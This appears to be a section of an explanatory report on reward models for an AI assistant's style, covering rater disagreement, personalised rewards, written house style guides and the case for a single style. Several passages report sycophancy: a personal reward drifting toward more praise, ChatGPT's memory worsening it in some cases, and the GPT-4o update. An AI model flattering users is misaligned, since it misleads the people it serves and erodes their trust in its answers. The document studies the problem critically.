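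Learning the spread takes far more ratings than learning the mean. If people are evenly split on a pair of replies, the share of 25 raters who choose one of them has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With three raters it is 29 points, too imprecise to reveal much about a particular pair. Jiang and colleagues' 12,500 comparisons covered only 500 pairs of replies. A reward model can pool information across similar pairs, and the small model in Ni and colleagues' study learned to predict the raters' split to within 9 points on average. The spread doesn't show whether people differ in taste or answer inconsistently. To find out, the developer would need to have some raters judge the same replies twice.

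### A different reward for each user

Personalisation is the only one of these methods that could give every user in the warmth example 5 points. The reward depends on who is asking, based on either a description of the person or their past messages. How much this can help depends on how stable people's tastes are.

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models can infer what a user wants from ten of that user's past questions. Adding the questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. They also trained a separate model to turn the questions into a list of likely wishes, and gave the reward model that list instead. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the result without any history, but accuracy stayed well below the 98% to 99% that Gemini reached with the true list.

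Small language models trained with some of these rewards got worse. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to train copies of a model with half a billion parameters, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before training, the model averaged about 0.14 on a score for meeting users' wishes. Two of the trained copies scored 0.33, but two others dropped to 0.09 and 0.08. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark was only weakly related to these results (rank correlation 0.37), and six models are too few to rule out chance.

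Recognising a person's own style is harder still. In Jangra and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 picked the text by the same author 81% of the time when both texts were the same kind of writing. When a language model had written both texts, but had been given a sample of the author's work for only one, GPT-4.1 picked the personalised text 68% of the time. That was not reliably better than the 63% from counting shared words and phrases. The writing model may have imitated the author badly, rather than GPT-4.1 judging badly, but the effect on a reward is much the same because it would be scoring this kind of text.

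An assistant could ask new users about their preferences, but training can narrow the questions too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to interview users before helping them. For one medical task, the model asked eight users with very different preferences the same three questions in the same order. The user who wanted technical depth and the one who wanted creative analogies both got a question about storytelling.

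A personal reward can also learn the wrong thing about a person. Someone who responds well to praise may get more and more of it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Personalised style probably needs limits that don't depend on the user's approval.

### A written house style

Newspapers and airlines have long dealt with differences in taste by writing a style guide. Raters then check whether a text follows the guide rather than whether they like it, and they can agree very well. In *DOCREWARD* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students from computing, marketing and design ranked versions of Word documents that contained the same text but looked different. They followed written guidelines on things like margins, fonts and headings, and their pairwise Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83.

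A reward model trained on 117,000 pairs of documents matched people's choices on 82% of 1,443 test pairs, compared with 69% for GPT-5. Human raters also ranked the output of six systems from best to worst. A small Qwen model trained only to produce working documents with the right text had an average rank of 4.06. Adding the reward model to its training as a style reward improved this to 2.84.

Tone would be harder. Anyone can see that a margin is too narrow, but the guidelines have no equivalent for a condescending phrase. Unlike readers of chat replies, the raters first saw the original human-made document and used it as a reference, which would make their rankings more alike. The training labels relied on the human-made version too. The researchers counted it as better than any copy made by a language model, and an AI judge used it as a reference when choosing between pairs of copies.

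High agreement under a guide shows that the guide is clear, but the guide may still be bad. Suppose the airline tells raters that a reply must answer the question in its first sentence and must never tell customers how to feel. Raters would easily agree that the curt and formal ticket replies pass and that the warm one fails because it contains "don't worry". If the airline wrote the second rule to avoid sounding condescending, it would also have trained its assistant not to reassure nervous flyers, and it could find this out only by asking travellers.

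### The case for one style

A single style has advantages, even if it suits some people better than others. Users learn what to expect, so someone who finds the assistant too chatty knows to ask for shorter answers. A travel agent who pastes replies into letters would rather have a consistent voice that needs light editing than one that changes between warm and formal from day to day.

A fixed style is also easier to test. A developer can ask each new version the same thousand questions and have trained raters check the answers against the same guide. If the share of replies that break a rule rises from 2% to 6%, the developer can tell that something has changed, whatever users think of it. If the style adapts to every user, the developer will find it much harder to tell a fault from a successful adjustment.

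OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update shows why it helps to publish such a standard. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could call the update a mistake even though its user tests had been positive. The written standard didn't prevent the release because OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, which the company has since promised to add.

None of this makes the chosen style correct. An airline that decides its assistant should be brief and plain is making a design decision, like choosing a uniform. Customers can dislike the decision, and the airline can defend it or change it. A reward model that enforces the house style with 95% accuracy has learned the airline's policy, and it would be just as accurate if the policy were bad.

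A developer can also write two or three house styles and let users choose. In the warmth example, one setting for 2 and another for 4 would satisfy everybody who picked the right one, without the developer having to infer their tastes. But each extra style needs its own guide and tests, and people who never open the settings would still get the default.
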